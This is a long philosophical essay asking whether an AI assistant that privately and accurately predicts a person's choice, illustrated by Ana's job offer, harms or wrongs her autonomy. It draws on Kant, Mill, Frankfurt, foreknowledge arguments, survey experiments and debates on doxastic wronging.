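# Whether accurate prediction of people's behavior by AI harms their autonomy

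## What counts as prediction, autonomy and harm

Behavioral prediction means forecasting what a particular person will choose or do, usually with a probability attached. Shops and lenders have long forecast their customers' behavior in bulk, and AI systems now do it person by person. A streaming service estimates which film a subscriber will play next, and an assistant that reads someone's mail and calendar could guess at much larger choices. Much of the concern about such systems centers on autonomy, which is roughly governing one's life by one's own reasons and values. The European Commission's expert group on AI put respect for autonomy first among its four ethical principles, as Prunkl (2023) points out in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, though such guidelines disagree about what the word covers. They mostly address manipulation or machines taking over human decisions.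 Setting those aside leaves the narrower question of whether an accurate forecast of someone's choice harms or wrongs that person when nobody uses it to manipulate them.

### Ana's job offer

Ana has a job offer in another city. The pay is better and the work is closer to what she trained for. Her reasons to stay are a sister with a new baby, a flat she likes and a choir. She has a week to answer and has not decided. Her AI assistant, which handles her mail and calendar with her permission, estimates a 93% chance that she will decline and does not share the estimate.

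The assistant forms a prediction when it arrives at that number. It discloses the prediction if it tells anyone, whether Ana, her sister or the employer. Acting on the prediction means treating Ana differently because of it. The assistant might stop showing her flats in the new city, or the employer, on learning the number, might give the job to the runner-up on Wednesday. Pre-emption is acting on a prediction of someone's choice before they have made it.

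Ana has an obvious grievance against the employer, because she lost an option while she was still weighing it. Telling her the number is less clearly bad and might even help her, but it gives her a new fact while she is deciding and could change what she does. Neither case can show whether the prediction itself affected her, because the employer's act or the disclosure may account for her whole complaint. So suppose that the assistant computes 93%, tells nobody, keeps showing her flats and deletes the figure on Friday. Her options, her information and her treatment are the same as if it had never run the calculation. Suppose too that it obtained its evidence properly, since she could object if it had read a diary she meant to keep from it. This case isolates the question, because any complaint she still has is about the assistant forming the prediction.

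The pure case is artificial, since few companies pay for forecasts they do not mean to use, but it tests whether prediction is objectionable apart from its effects. If Ana can object even when nothing follows from the forecast, rules about the use of predictions will not fully address her objection. Otherwise, the rules need only cover disclosure and use.

The case is uncomfortable partly because Ana and the assistant are both considering the same event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers who follow Kant distinguish a theoretical point of view, from which people work out which effects will follow from which causes, from a practical one, from which they make up their minds. The assistant is predicting what Ana will do, while Ana is deciding what to do. No fact about her, including the 93%, can settle that decision, because she would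 still have to decide how much weight to give the fact.

### What accuracy means for one person

A probability about a single choice is hard to judge right or wrong. If Ana accepts the job, she has not refuted the assistant, because its 93% forecast left a 7% chance that she would. But anyone can check a series of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p it uses, a share p of the choices given that probability occur. For example, about 93 in 100 choices forecast at 93% happen, as do about 60 in 100 of those forecast at 60%. In symbols, P(choice occurs | forecast = p) = p.

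Forecasts can be calibrated without distinguishing between individuals. If 700 of 1,000 people with offers like Ana's will decline, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by using only the group average and giving everyone a 70% chance of declining. A second forecaster might use each person's circumstances to give 500 people a 93% chance and the rest a 47% chance. If 465 people in the first group and 235 in the second decline, these forecasts are also calibrated, but they separate the likely refusals from the more uncertain cases. The Brier score, a standard measure, reflects this improvement. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where a refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0, and lower is better. The group average scores 0.21 and the individual forecasts about 0.157.

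People are troubled by forecasts fitted to them individually. Ana can hear that 70% of people in her position decline without feeling that anyone has looked at her. The 93% forecast draws on her sister, her flat and the spring rehearsals already in her calendar. The two forecasts differ in degree, however, because the assistant learned what such details tend to mean from other people's lives. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, reject some critics' objection that a system cannot treat a person as an individual if it always assesses them by reference to others. They argue that generalizing is compatible with treating people as individuals, so long as the information captures the morally important facts about the person in fine enough detail.

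They worry more about reliance on past behavior. An autonomous life may involve changes of habit and character, and a system that tracks clicks records what people do but can miss what they would like to want. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. An assistant with ten years' evidence of Ana staying put might miss that she is tired of it. The question in this report assumes an assistant that does not make this mistake, and how closely real systems approach that has to be measured.

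### What would reduce Ana's autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides philosophers' conditions for autonomy into two kinds. Competency conditions cover rational thought, self-control and freedom from things like systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the desires and values a person acts on be in some sense the person's own, and most of the disagreement is about what that sense is.

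One influential answer is endorsement, which Harry Frankfurt set out in an essay included in Watson's (1982) collection *Free Will*. People have first-order desires to do things and second-order desires about what to desire. Frankfurt gives most importance to second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to move you to act. He imagines two drug addicts with the same physiological condition who always give in. One hates the addiction and fights it. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which desire they act on. Only the unwilling addict takes the drug against their own will, because only that addict has a second-order volition. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but later writers adopted his model for autonomy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains.

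Ana wants both to go and to stay. Suppose she wants to act on her ambition, but on the last evening she writes the refusal out of dread of the unfamiliar. On Frankfurt's account, her autonomy has suffered, although she did something she wanted to do. If she is instead content to act on her love for her sister, her autonomy is intact, however strong that love is and however easily others could predict her choice.

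Requiring endorsement can be too strict, because people can act from traits that are plainly their own but that they do not approve of. Partly for this reason, Gerald Dworkin, another early defender of the approach, stopped requiring that people identify with their desires and required only that they be able to ask whether they do. On that version, Ana would become less autonomous only if she lost the ability to ask whether she wants to be someone governed by dread. The approach also risks a regress. Watson objects that higher-order desires are just more desires, with no special authority, and an upbringing that shaped Ana's wishes may also have shaped her judgments of them.

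John Christman responds by including the history of a person's values in his test of autonomy. As Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) explain in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, the person must be competent, and sustained reflection on their values and how they came to hold them must not leave them alienated. People are alienated in this sense if they can't fit those values into an acceptable story of their own life. Ana's autonomy would therefore be reduced if, on seeing that her horror of leaving came from years of parental scaremongering, she could no longer accept it as her own. Prunkl draws on Christman to argue that watching what users do cannot settle whether a system has undermined their autonomy, and that one has to find out whether they endorse their decisions on reflection. The assistant's estimate cannot settle this for Ana either, because it could be 93% whether she will stay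 out of love or out of dread.

Other philosophers hold that Ana governs herself only if her motives, or the processes behind them, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does. One test is whether she would reconsider if the salary doubled or her sister moved to the new city. If she would refuse regardless, her autonomy is reduced. The 93% applies only to the offer as it stands, not to what she would do with a different one. A less demanding version requires only that she can revise her motives in light of her own beliefs and desires, even when she is mistaken about the facts. She would fail this requirement if indoctrination had left her unable to question her own attitudes. The encyclopedia's entry on personal autonomy raises Othello as a difficulty for the more demanding version. Even if jealousy made him incapable of weighing the evidence about Desdemona, he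 would still seem to be the author of what he does.

The same entry describes an incompatibilist account, on which people are not self-governing if outside causes fully determine their choices. If that is right, Ana's autonomy depends on whether such causes exist, not on whether anybody has used them to make a forecast.

Relational accounts add social conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* distinguishes causal versions, on which relationships help or hinder the development of autonomy, from constitutive ones, on which the right social conditions are part of what autonomy is. It discusses a hard case close to Ana's, Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who willingly moves to a new city for her husband's job and counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. Because she seems wholehearted, she may well qualify as autonomous on Frankfurt's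 account, a conclusion many feminist philosophers resist. Marina Oshana defends a constitutive view that requires real power over the main directions of one's life. Rubel and colleagues report that, on her view, a person lacks autonomy if others have the power to cripple their ability to determine how they live, even if they never use it.

On Oshana's account, Ana's autonomy would be reduced if a partner or an employer held that kind of power over where she lives and works, even if nothing inside her changed. Critics reply that the concept of autonomy loses its neutrality if it includes such conditions, because a person who freely and reflectively chooses a life under someone else's authority then cannot count as autonomous. But relational accounts, unlike inward-looking ones, allow that a forecast might matter to Ana's autonomy without affecting her mind, if it changes her position relative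 to whoever holds it. This possibility leads toward the idea of domination, or subjection to another's power to interfere at will.

Prunkl divides autonomy into authenticity and agency, a distinction designed for discussing AI. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are not the product of manipulative or distorting outside influence. Agency means that the person can act on them and has meaningful options to choose among. Prunkl lists manipulation, deception and adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want whatever is on offer, among the threats to authenticity. An assistant that showed Ana only local vacancies until she stopped wanting anything else would be causing adaptive preference formation. The threats to agency include lost opportunities, lost freedoms, paternalism, and the loss of competence that may follow from routinely handing decisions over.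 The employer who withdraws the offer on Wednesday takes away an opportunity. Neither list includes making a prediction and keeping it private. The closest entry is large-scale surveillance, which Prunkl treats as an indirect way of restricting basic liberties.

### Harm, wrong and four positions

A harm makes someone worse off, while a wrong violates what they are owed, even if it leaves them no worse off. If a stronger candidate had beaten Ana to the job, she would have been worse off, but nobody would have wronged her. If a friend had hidden the offer letter because they were sure she would be lonely in the new city, they would have wronged her even if they were right.

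Hiding the letter is a case of paternalism, which means interfering with someone's actions or knowledge, against their will, for their own good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, paternalism offends against autonomy because the person who interferes has judged the other unfit to work out what is good for them. This is a poor model for a wrong that lies in forming a prediction, even though both involve a judgment about the person. The paternalist also interferes, which the silent assistant does not do, and predicting that Ana will decline does not imply that she is unfit to choose.

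Complaints of harm and complaints of wrong can both be about autonomy, because the word has several meanings. Joel Feinberg distinguished four, which Rubel and colleagues adopt: the capacity for self-government, the successful exercise of that capacity, an ideal of character, and a right. If autonomy is part of well-being, as John Stuart Mill held, then anything that reduces a person's exercise of it harms them. But others can violate a person's right to autonomy without affecting either the capacity or its exercise. The fact that the forecast changed nothing in Ana's life is therefore a good answer to the charge that it harmed her, but it doesn't fully answer the charge that she was wronged.

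Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, often without their knowledge. An assistant that used its model of Ana to find the worry that would sway her decision would be manipulating her. The dispute is about forecasts that nobody uses to manipulate people.

There are four competing views of such forecasts. The first is that the assistant takes nothing from Ana, because her reasons, her options and her authorship of the choice are the same as if nobody had predicted it. The second is that predicting her choice is disrespectful in itself, because it treats a matter she is still deciding as a fact about her to calculate. The third is that prediction closes an open future, meaning one in which she still has real alternatives and can settle which of them comes about. The fourth is that the harm lies in power, because anyone who can foresee Ana's choices is able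 to pre-empt them, and this leaves her worse off even if they never do.

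## The case that being predicted takes nothing away

The simplest view of Ana's case is that the assistant's secret forecast leaves her just as free as before. Two famous defenses of this idea rest on very different accounts of freedom. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant granted that someone who knew all of a man's motives, and everything outside him that could act on them, could calculate his future conduct as surely as an eclipse, but held that the man would still be free. Half a century later, in *A System of Logic*, Mill argued that people already live with this kind of foreknowledge and do not mind it.

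### Kant and Mill on predictable people

Kant could hold that a predictable person is free only because he placed freedom outside time. He gives the example of a thief. If earlier causes made the theft inevitable, it seems pointless to say that the thief ought not to have stolen. Some philosophers answered that the thief was free because the causes were his own thoughts and desires. Kant called this a "wretched subterfuge", since those thoughts and desires had earlier causes too. He said it left people with the freedom of a turnspit, a device that turns roasting meat by itself once wound up. In Kant's own view, the thief's actions in time are predictable because they follow from his character, but the source of that character is the thief as he is in himself, outside time. Anyone who doubts that people have such a self needs another argument that predictable people can be free.

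Mill's argument does not depend on such a self. He thought that if we knew a person thoroughly, and knew every inducement acting on them, we could predict their conduct as surely as any physical event. But he denied that this involves compulsion. For Mill, a motive causes an act in the sense that acts of that kind regularly follow motives of that kind, and a regularity does not force anyone to do anything. He also observed that people who know us intimately are often sure what we will do, and that we do not feel less free because of it. We may even resent their doubts. If Ana borrowed money from her sister, she would be hurt to hear her sister say that Ana would "probably" pay it back.

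Mill blamed the feeling that predictability is oppressive on fatalism, the belief that what is coming will come whatever anyone does. People who believe that their acts follow from their character, and their character from their upbringing, easily come to think that they cannot change. Mill considered this a serious error, because a person's wish to change is one of the causes that shape their character. Although they cannot become different just by willing it, they can choose to do things that will change them. If Ana dislikes how reliably she stays put, she could spend a month working in the new city, and the assistant's estimate might then be quite different.

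The comparison with intimates is weak in one respect, because Ana's sister knows her through a shared life and Ana can predict her sister in return. Neither is true of a company's assistant. A defender of the assistant can accept that Ana therefore has good reasons to trust her sister more, and still argue that neither her sister's private confidence nor the assistant's 93% changes what Ana is able to choose.

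### Foreknowledge and the fixed past

Theologians have long worried about a more extreme predictor, a God who knows everything anyone will do. If somebody already knows that Ana will decline, it can seem that she has to. One common argument for this misplaces the word "necessarily".

Nobody can know something false, so it is necessarily true that if somebody knows Ana will decline, she will decline. It does not follow that if somebody knows this, she must decline. That conclusion would also require that the knowledge could not have been absent. Similarly, it is necessarily true that if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but he could still have married years ago. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* treats the whole conflict between foreknowledge and freedom as an error of this kind.

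In 1965, the philosopher Nelson Pike published an argument that avoids the error. In effect, he derives the missing premise from the fact that nobody can change the past. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004), adapted to Ana, goes roughly as follows.

1. Yesterday God believed that Ana would decline, and God cannot be mistaken.
2. Nobody can now do anything about what God believed yesterday, because it is past.
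3. It is impossible that God believed this and that Ana accepts.
4. If nobody can do anything about one fact, and that fact guarantees another, nobody can do anything about the other.
5. So Ana cannot do anything but decline. If acting freely requires being able to act otherwise, she does not decline freely.

Philosophers broadly agree that the argument from God's foreknowledge to the absence of free will is valid, but they dispute its premises. Boethius held that God is outside time, so none of God's beliefs are in the past. William of Ockham held that God's past beliefs are not among the parts of the past that no one can control.

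A defender of the assistant needs neither reply, because step 3 is false of a fallible forecaster. Pike himself contrasted such a forecaster with God, as Pendergraft explains in *Nelson Pike's Contribution to the Philosophy of Religion*. Suppose Smith correctly believes that Jones will go to the beach on Saturday. Jones can still stay at home that day, though he doesn't, and if he did, Smith would have been wrong. If God holds the belief, Jones can stay at home only if he can bring it about that God was mistaken, believed something else or did not exist. Pike argued that Jones can do none of these.

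Ana's position is like that of Jones with Smith. She cannot undo the assistant's calculation, but she can still accept the job, an outcome to which the assistant gave a 7% chance. This would be true even if the assistant had a perfect record, because a system that had been right about ten thousand choices could still be wrong about the next one. Pike's argument requires a believer who cannot be wrong.

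One of Pike's critics, John Turk Saunders, pointed out that some facts about the past depend on what happens later. Caesar died 2,009 years before Saunders wrote his paper, but that would not be a fact if Saunders had written it a year later. Philosophers call these soft facts, as opposed to hard facts like Caesar's death on the steps of the Senate. If the assistant made its calculation on Tuesday, it is a hard fact by Wednesday that it did so. Whether it gave the higher probability to what Ana ends up doing is a soft fact, and on Wednesday that is still up to her.

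### The removal test

The example of the secret forecast suggests a general test, which is to compare the person's situation with what it would be if only the forecast were removed. If there is no difference in what they can do, what they know, which reasons they have or how they weigh them, the forecast has not limited them, and anything that does limit them would do so without it.

The secret forecast doesn't change how Ana decides. If dread of the unfamiliar is going to determine her choice, it would do so without the 93% forecast. Her answers to Frankfurt's and Christman's questions about her motives would also be the same. Only on a relational account of autonomy could the forecast affect her autonomy, and only if it gives its holder some power over her.

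An act can pass the removal test and still be wrong. Suppose a stranger watches Ana at home through a hidden camera, tells nobody and destroys the recording. Her options and reasons are the same as if it had never happened, yet the stranger has clearly wronged her. The test is good evidence that a secret forecast does not harm Ana's autonomy, but anyone who also claims that the forecast does not wrong her has to explain how the assistant differs from the stranger.

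The obvious explanation is that the stranger took something Ana had kept private, whereas the assistant drew a conclusion from mail and a calendar she had given it. This explanation works well enough for an inference about a job. It is less convincing when a company infers a pregnancy from a shopping list, because customers don't share their shopping lists for that purpose. But their complaint in that case seems to be about what the company found out, and it would be just as strong if the company had not predicted any of their choices.

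### Acting in character

As Mill's remark about resenting doubt suggests, people are predictable partly because they act on their values. If Ana finds a wallet with €200 in it, her friends can be nearly certain that she will return it, because they know she is honest. She could make herself less predictable by tossing a coin whenever she found a wallet, but nobody would think this made her freer. If she tossed a coin over the job, the best available forecast would fall from 93% to 50% because she would have left the decision to chance.

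Someone can also be predictable because they respond to reasons. A forecaster who understood Ana might put her chance of declining at 93% for the present offer, 60% if the salary doubled and 15% if her sister moved to the new city. Her chance of declining would be 50% in all three cases if she decided by tossing a coin, and might be 99% in all three if she refused every offer out of rigid habit. A single high or low forecast is therefore weak evidence of whether she governs herself, and it is more useful to know how the forecast would change with her reasons.

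Mill went further and agreed with the saying that only a person of confirmed virtue is completely free, because such a person has made their character what they wanted it to be. That person would also be very easy to predict. But predictability is not a sign of freedom. Frankfurt's unwilling addict always gives in to the drug, and anyone who knows the addict could predict it.

The argument from character also suits some choices better than others. Ana would be insulted if her friends doubted that she would return the wallet. But she is torn about the job, and a friend's certainty about her choice might bother her more than a friend's doubt. The friend may be sure because they have noticed which considerations usually matter most to her, but Ana could still find it strange that her decision is so predictable when she is working hard to make it.

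### Determinism and authority

AI can forecast people's behavior well even if earlier causes don't determine it. This matters because critics can argue that successful prediction is evidence of determinism, and therefore against freedom. Suppose Ana's choice is partly a matter of chance, and she has a real 7% chance of accepting. Then the best possible forecast is a 93% chance that she declines, and a long series of such forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.

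Mill thought that causes determine all conduct, but he did not expect anyone to forecast individuals exactly. He compared the study of human nature to the study of tides. The sun and moon account for most of the tide, so tide tables are roughly right, while the wind and the shape of the sea floor cause differences that nobody can fully calculate. A roughly accurate forecast is evidence that a few large causes matter a great deal, but it doesn't show whether the rest is due to chance or to causes nobody has measured.

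Some scientists have concluded from brain scans that people lack free will. Live Science's *Evidence refuting free will is being misinterpreted, scientists argue* considers the choice to press a button with the left or right hand. Predictions from brain activity might be right about 60% of the time, which could be statistically significant, but they might detect only a tendency toward one hand, not a firm decision. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias (2015) objects to the inference itself. He describes lying awake choosing between opening sentences for an essay while neurons fired in his brain. He thinks this activity explains both how he could consider the options and why he has free will.

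Much higher accuracy would be better evidence. If a system correctly predicted almost every choice that almost everyone made, that would leave little room for the undetermined choices that incompatibilists think freedom requires. They would then have reason to worry about what causes people's choices, but not about the system. If they are right, Ana was unfree before anyone built the assistant, and deleting its forecast would not free her.

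Another objection, popularized by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, is that once algorithms know people better than people know themselves, authority over decisions will pass to the algorithms. The assistant may well predict Ana better than she could predict herself, but knowing what she will do does not entitle anyone to decide for her. A waiter who has served her every week for years may be surer than she is that she will order the fish, but he still has to ask. The 93% also does not show whether declining is a good idea, because people can make mistakes predictably. Even if a system also knew which choice was best for her, she could refuse its advice, as she could a wise friend's.

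Harari's worry is more plausible as a claim about how people will use such systems. If Ana gets used to asking the assistant what she would choose, and stops working it out herself, she may become worse at deciding. Prunkl lists this kind of loss of competence among the threats to autonomy. But the loss comes from relying on forecasts, and it could happen even if the forecasts were inaccurate.

### What people think of perfect prediction

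In *Free Will* (2012), the writer Sam Harris imagined scientists who could read a person's brain and know what the person would decide before the person did. He used the example to argue that free will is an illusion. Researchers have since asked whether ordinary people draw the same conclusion.

*It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) reports three experiments. In the first, participants read about future brain scanners that could predict people's decisions perfectly, and in one version the scientists could also manipulate those decisions. The second experiment put more stress on the idea that the mind is physical, and the third replaced the scanners with mindreaders. In all three, most participants attributed free will to the person in the story unless manipulation was possible.

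Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, report answers from 122 students at Georgia State University to a scenario about perfect prediction. Jill agrees to wear a scanner cap for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict all her decisions, including how she votes, with 100% accuracy before she is aware of making them. They also predict her attempts to trick them by changing her mind, but they cannot alter her brain activity. On a seven-point scale, 91% of the students agreed to some degree that Jill voted for Governor of her own free will, and 90% that she was responsible for how she voted. Only 12% agreed that people would not have free will if this technology existed.

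Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols suspected that participants in the 2014 study had not really accepted that the prediction was perfect. In *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics* (2017), they gave scenarios from that study to new participants online and analyzed answers from 102 of them. Of those who read about prediction alone, 94% said that Jill's choice was free, while everyone who read about manipulation said that it was not. But 69% of those who called the predicted choice free also said that Jill could have voted for someone else after the brain activity used to predict her vote had occurred, and 84% said that she could have changed her mind once she became aware of how she was going to vote.

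These participants might have meant only that Jill could have chosen differently if her brain activity had been different, which is consistent with the story. Rose and colleagues therefore told another 68 people that Jill pressed a button with her left hand, and asked whether someone with exactly the same brain activity could still decide to use their right hand. Average agreement on a seven-point scale was 5.2 when the scientists only predicted the choice and 3.1 when they manipulated it. A statistical analysis was also consistent with people first judging Jill to be free, then adjusting their understanding of the story to match. Rose and colleagues conclude that people bring a belief in undetermined choice to the story, so their answers are poor evidence that they think freedom is compatible with perfect prediction.

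Not all of their results agree. In an earlier button experiment, 97% of those who read only about prediction called Jill's choice free, but only 24% said that she could have used her other hand after the brain activity occurred. Most of them apparently accepted that the brain activity had settled her choice and still called it free. Yet 62% said that she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her decision, which is hard to reconcile with their answer about her other hand.

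The disagreement matters less for Ana than for Jill. Rose and colleagues fault people for assuming that Jill could have defeated a perfect prediction, but the same assumption about Ana would be right, because the assistant's forecast is fallible. The surveys are weaker evidence on whether prediction wrongs anyone. The researchers asked whether Jill was free and responsible, not whether she had grounds for complaint, and she had agreed to wear the cap. Someone could think she voted freely and still object to neuroscientists scanning voters without their consent.

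### Disclosure and action

The removal test favors the assistant only while it keeps the forecast to itself and does nothing with it. If it tells Ana the number, or if the employer sees it and withdraws the offer, removing the forecast changes what she knows or what she can choose. Smaller uses can fail the test too. If the assistant drafts a polite refusal for her to send or delete, the forecast saves her a few minutes of typing, but the draft might also make declining a little easier than accepting.

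## The case that being predicted is disrespectful in itself

A stranger who secretly films Ana at home wrongs her without changing anything in her life. Some philosophers think people can wrong each other in the same way through what they believe. If so, Ana might have a complaint about the secret 93% even though it passes the removal test. The assistant predicted her decision from evidence about her, as it might predict the weather, when the decision was hers and it could have asked her. The philosophers who developed this idea were writing about spouses, friends and strangers, so the argument has to succeed for people before anyone can extend it to a machine.

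### Strawson's two stances

*How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (Marušić and White, 2018) builds on P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", which contrasts two stances people can take toward one another. In one, the participant stance, we relate to someone as a person who answers for what they do. We are grateful when they go out of their way for us and resentful when they disregard us. Strawson called these responses reactive attitudes and thought they rest on an expectation of goodwill. If Ana's colleague forgets to pass on a message, she may resent it, but her resentment should fade if he had no reason to think it mattered to her.

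In the objective stance, we see someone as a thing to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson observed that if our attitude to someone is wholly objective, we may fight them or even negotiate with them, but we can at most pretend to quarrel or reason with them.

Forecasting looks like part of the objective stance. The philosopher Carissa Véliz charges that prediction treats people as inert objects. Basu makes a similar complaint about Sherlock Holmes in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*. The people Holmes meets feel insulted by his conclusions about them, even when he is right and even when he has only worked out what they ate for breakfast. Basu suggests that they take offense at how he forms his beliefs, because he observes everyone as an object to study and predict.

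However, the Holmes example doesn't fit a complaint about unspoken predictions well, because Holmes announces his conclusions. In the film scene that Basu quotes, he tells the young Watson that Watson's shape shows he has eaten many custard tarts. Watson rightly calls this rude, but he might not have minded if Holmes had kept the thought to himself.

### A promise to stop drinking

Suppose Ben promises his wife Carla that he will stop drinking. Carla looks up the relapse statistics, finds that 40% of people in his position drink again within a year, and puts the chance that he will keep his promise at 60%. Ben is hurt because he expected her to either believe or disbelieve him, and she has done neither.

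Ben's promise is puzzling because he has seen the statistics too. The philosopher Berislav Marušić discusses such cases in *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), and in *Belief and Difficult Action* he describes two difficulties with them. Ben risks misleading Carla if he promises something he may well not do, and it is unclear how Carla can rationally trust him when she has the same evidence. *Promising to Try* (2015) sets out a dilemma that Marušić raises for the suggestion that Ben promise only to try. If trying requires Ben to resist temptation, he is again promising against the evidence, and if it does not, he has committed himself to too little.

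Marušić's solution in *Evidence and Agency* is that reasons for a decision differ from reasons for a prediction. Ben should decide whether to drink by thinking about his health and his marriage, not by asking how often people like him fail. If staying sober is important to him, he can rationally believe he will do it, even against the evidence. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2021) retells Marušić's example of a couple at the altar who think half of all marriages end in divorce. It would be perverse for one of them to promise to stay for life and add that there is a significant chance they will leave.

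Ben can still use the statistics, for instance to decide which pubs to avoid. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler say the difficulty is considering evidence when making a decision without turning the decision into an estimate of what one will do.

Carla can't reason in quite the same way, because whether Ben drinks is up to him, not her. Marušić and White draw on Strawson to explain her side of the case. They describe a partner who has betrayed someone's trust and says it will not happen again. The other person can believe the partner, distrust them, or calculate from their character and circumstances that there is, say, a 60% chance they will do as they say. Someone who calculates leaves no room for believing the partner, because they decide from the facts alone. Even if Carla put the chance that Ben would keep his promise at 95%, she would still be treating the promise as one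 more piece of evidence about him.

Marušić, as quoted by Basu, concludes that trying to predict what people close to us will do distorts our relationship with them, however good our evidence. Basu finds this too strong, because predicting people well is sometimes a way of caring for them. Carla might foresee that Ben will find the office party difficult and offer to collect him early, while still trusting him to keep his promise. Ben is hurt because she consulted the statistics instead of taking his word, not simply because she predicted his behavior.

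Ana's case is different because she has promised nothing and told the assistant nothing about her decision, so it has no statement of hers to disregard. If it had asked her on Tuesday what she was going to do, she would have said she didn't know. Her case would be closer to Ben's if she had announced that she was taking the job and the assistant had kept its estimate at 93% anyway.

### How a belief could wrong someone

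Even if Ben's hurt is understandable, it is hard to see how Carla could wrong him by believing something. Marušić and White identify two problems with this idea. First, moral reasons seem to be the wrong kind of reason for a belief. It would be unkind of Carla to think that Ben will relapse, but that isn't evidence that he won't. Second, moral reasons seem redundant. If her evidence is poor, she should not believe that he will relapse, whatever she owes him. If her evidence is good, it seems to settle what she should believe without any moral reasons.

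Marušić and White approach both problems through an example that the philosopher Miranda Fricker took from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. In Ripley's room, Marge finds a ring that she had given to her missing fiancé, and she suspects foul play. The fiancé's father, Herbert, dismisses this as female intuition. For Fricker, Herbert wrongs Marge because prejudice makes him give her less credibility than his evidence supports. For Marušić and White, he wrongs her by explaining away her reasons when he should have answered them. They compare him with Alfred, a snob who decides that Betty's genuine Rolex must be fake because someone like her could not afford one. Alfred also misjudges the evidence out of contempt, but he does not explain away Betty's reasons, and it is much less clear that his belief about the watch wrongs her.

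They borrow an idea from the philosopher Tyler Burge to show how a belief could involve such a failure without being irrational. Burge holds that we are entitled to accept what a rational person tells us, without first collecting evidence that such people are reliable, unless we have special reasons for doubt. Carla can therefore legitimately form a belief about Ben either by taking his word or by weighing the evidence, and morality may require her to take his word. This moral requirement is not the wrong kind of reason for belief, because believing a person is already a sound way to form beliefs. Nor is it redundant, because the evidence alone does not determine which way she should use.

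On this account, Carla could wrong Ben by refusing to believe him even if what she ends up believing is true, so accuracy would be no defense for a predictor. But Marušić and White do not claim that we wrong people whenever we fail to believe them, and they allow that the objective attitude is sometimes right. Ben's broken promises might well be a special reason for doubt. They aim to explain how disbelief can wrong someone, and leave open exactly what people owe each other. Their account gives Ana a complaint only if she is entitled to expect that nobody will form a view of her decision without consulting her, which is much more than being entitled to have someone take her word.

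### Wrongs that are also mistakes

*Doxastic Wronging* (Basu and Schroeder, 2018) is the best-known defense of the view that one person can wrong another through what they believe about them, apart from anything the belief leads to. Basu and Schroeder call this doxastic wronging. Their main example is someone who has struggled with alcohol for years and has been sober for eight months. At a reception, this person resists the temptation to drink, but a guest spills wine on their sleeve. When they get home, their spouse smells it, and they can see that the spouse thinks they have been drinking. If the spouse apologized for not investigating further, or for letting the suspicion show, but still believed it, the apology would seem incomplete. Basu and Schroeder infer that the belief itself is part of the wrong.

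They also hold that every such belief falls short of the standards for rational belief. They argue that apologizing for a belief whose only fault was that it turned out to be false would be like apologizing for taking back a book you had every right to take back. The spouse's evidence looks quite good, so they need to explain why the belief still falls short. They appeal to moral encroachment, the view that a belief needs more evidence when more is morally at stake. For example, if 90% confidence is normally enough, the spouse might need 99% before concluding that a recovering alcoholic has relapsed.

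On their view, a forecast wrongs nobody if it has enough support to meet even the raised standard. The standard for Ana would probably not rise by much, because declining a job is nothing to be ashamed of. Quanbeck, in *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry*, reports that Schroeder's separate account is even more favorable to accurate predictors, since on that account a belief wrongs someone only if it falsely diminishes them.

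Basu is less willing to treat accuracy as decisive. In one of Basu's examples, a racist hermit sees a photograph of a man called Sanjeev and concludes that he smells of curry. The belief is true, because Sanjeev has just cooked curry, and Sanjeev will never learn of it, but Basu thinks the hermit wrongs him. However, the hermit has terrible grounds for the belief, so the example does not count against well-supported forecasts. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu accepts that a belief could meet the raised standard and still wrong someone. Basu also raises the possibility that people sometimes take a moral risk by getting things right, as when they learn private facts that somebody else has posted online, but is not confident that such cases exist. A forecast that revealed Ana's medical history might be one, but her complaint would then be about privacy, as with the pregnancy inferred from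 a shopping list.

### Degrees of confidence

The assistant puts the probability that Ana will decline at 93%, which is short of flatly believing that she will. Enoch and Spectre argue in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* that cases of this kind undermine the idea that a belief can itself wrong someone. They ask what happens if the spouse who smells wine only raises the probability that their partner has been drinking from 0.1 to 0.8, without ever concluding that it's true. The partner would be hurt for the same reason as before and might expect the same apology. The same is true if the spouse believes only that their partner has probably been drinking.

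Moral encroachment cannot easily explain these complaints. It raises the amount of evidence someone needs before they may believe something outright, but a probability has no such threshold and should match the evidence. If the spouse's evidence supports 0.8, staying at 0.1 would be a mistake. Enoch and Spectre take this as a reason to doubt the explanation even for outright belief, since the complaint seems the same in every version.

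A defender could accept that morality sometimes forbids a belief that the evidence requires. Enoch and Spectre reply that the spouse would then have to think something like "the evidence shows that you have been drinking, but I refuse to believe it on moral grounds", which is barely coherent. The partner might not be pleased either, since innocent people usually want others to look hard at the evidence and see that they are innocent. Enoch and Spectre compare this wish to wanting someone to find you attractive, which can matter a great deal even though nobody wrongs you if they don't.

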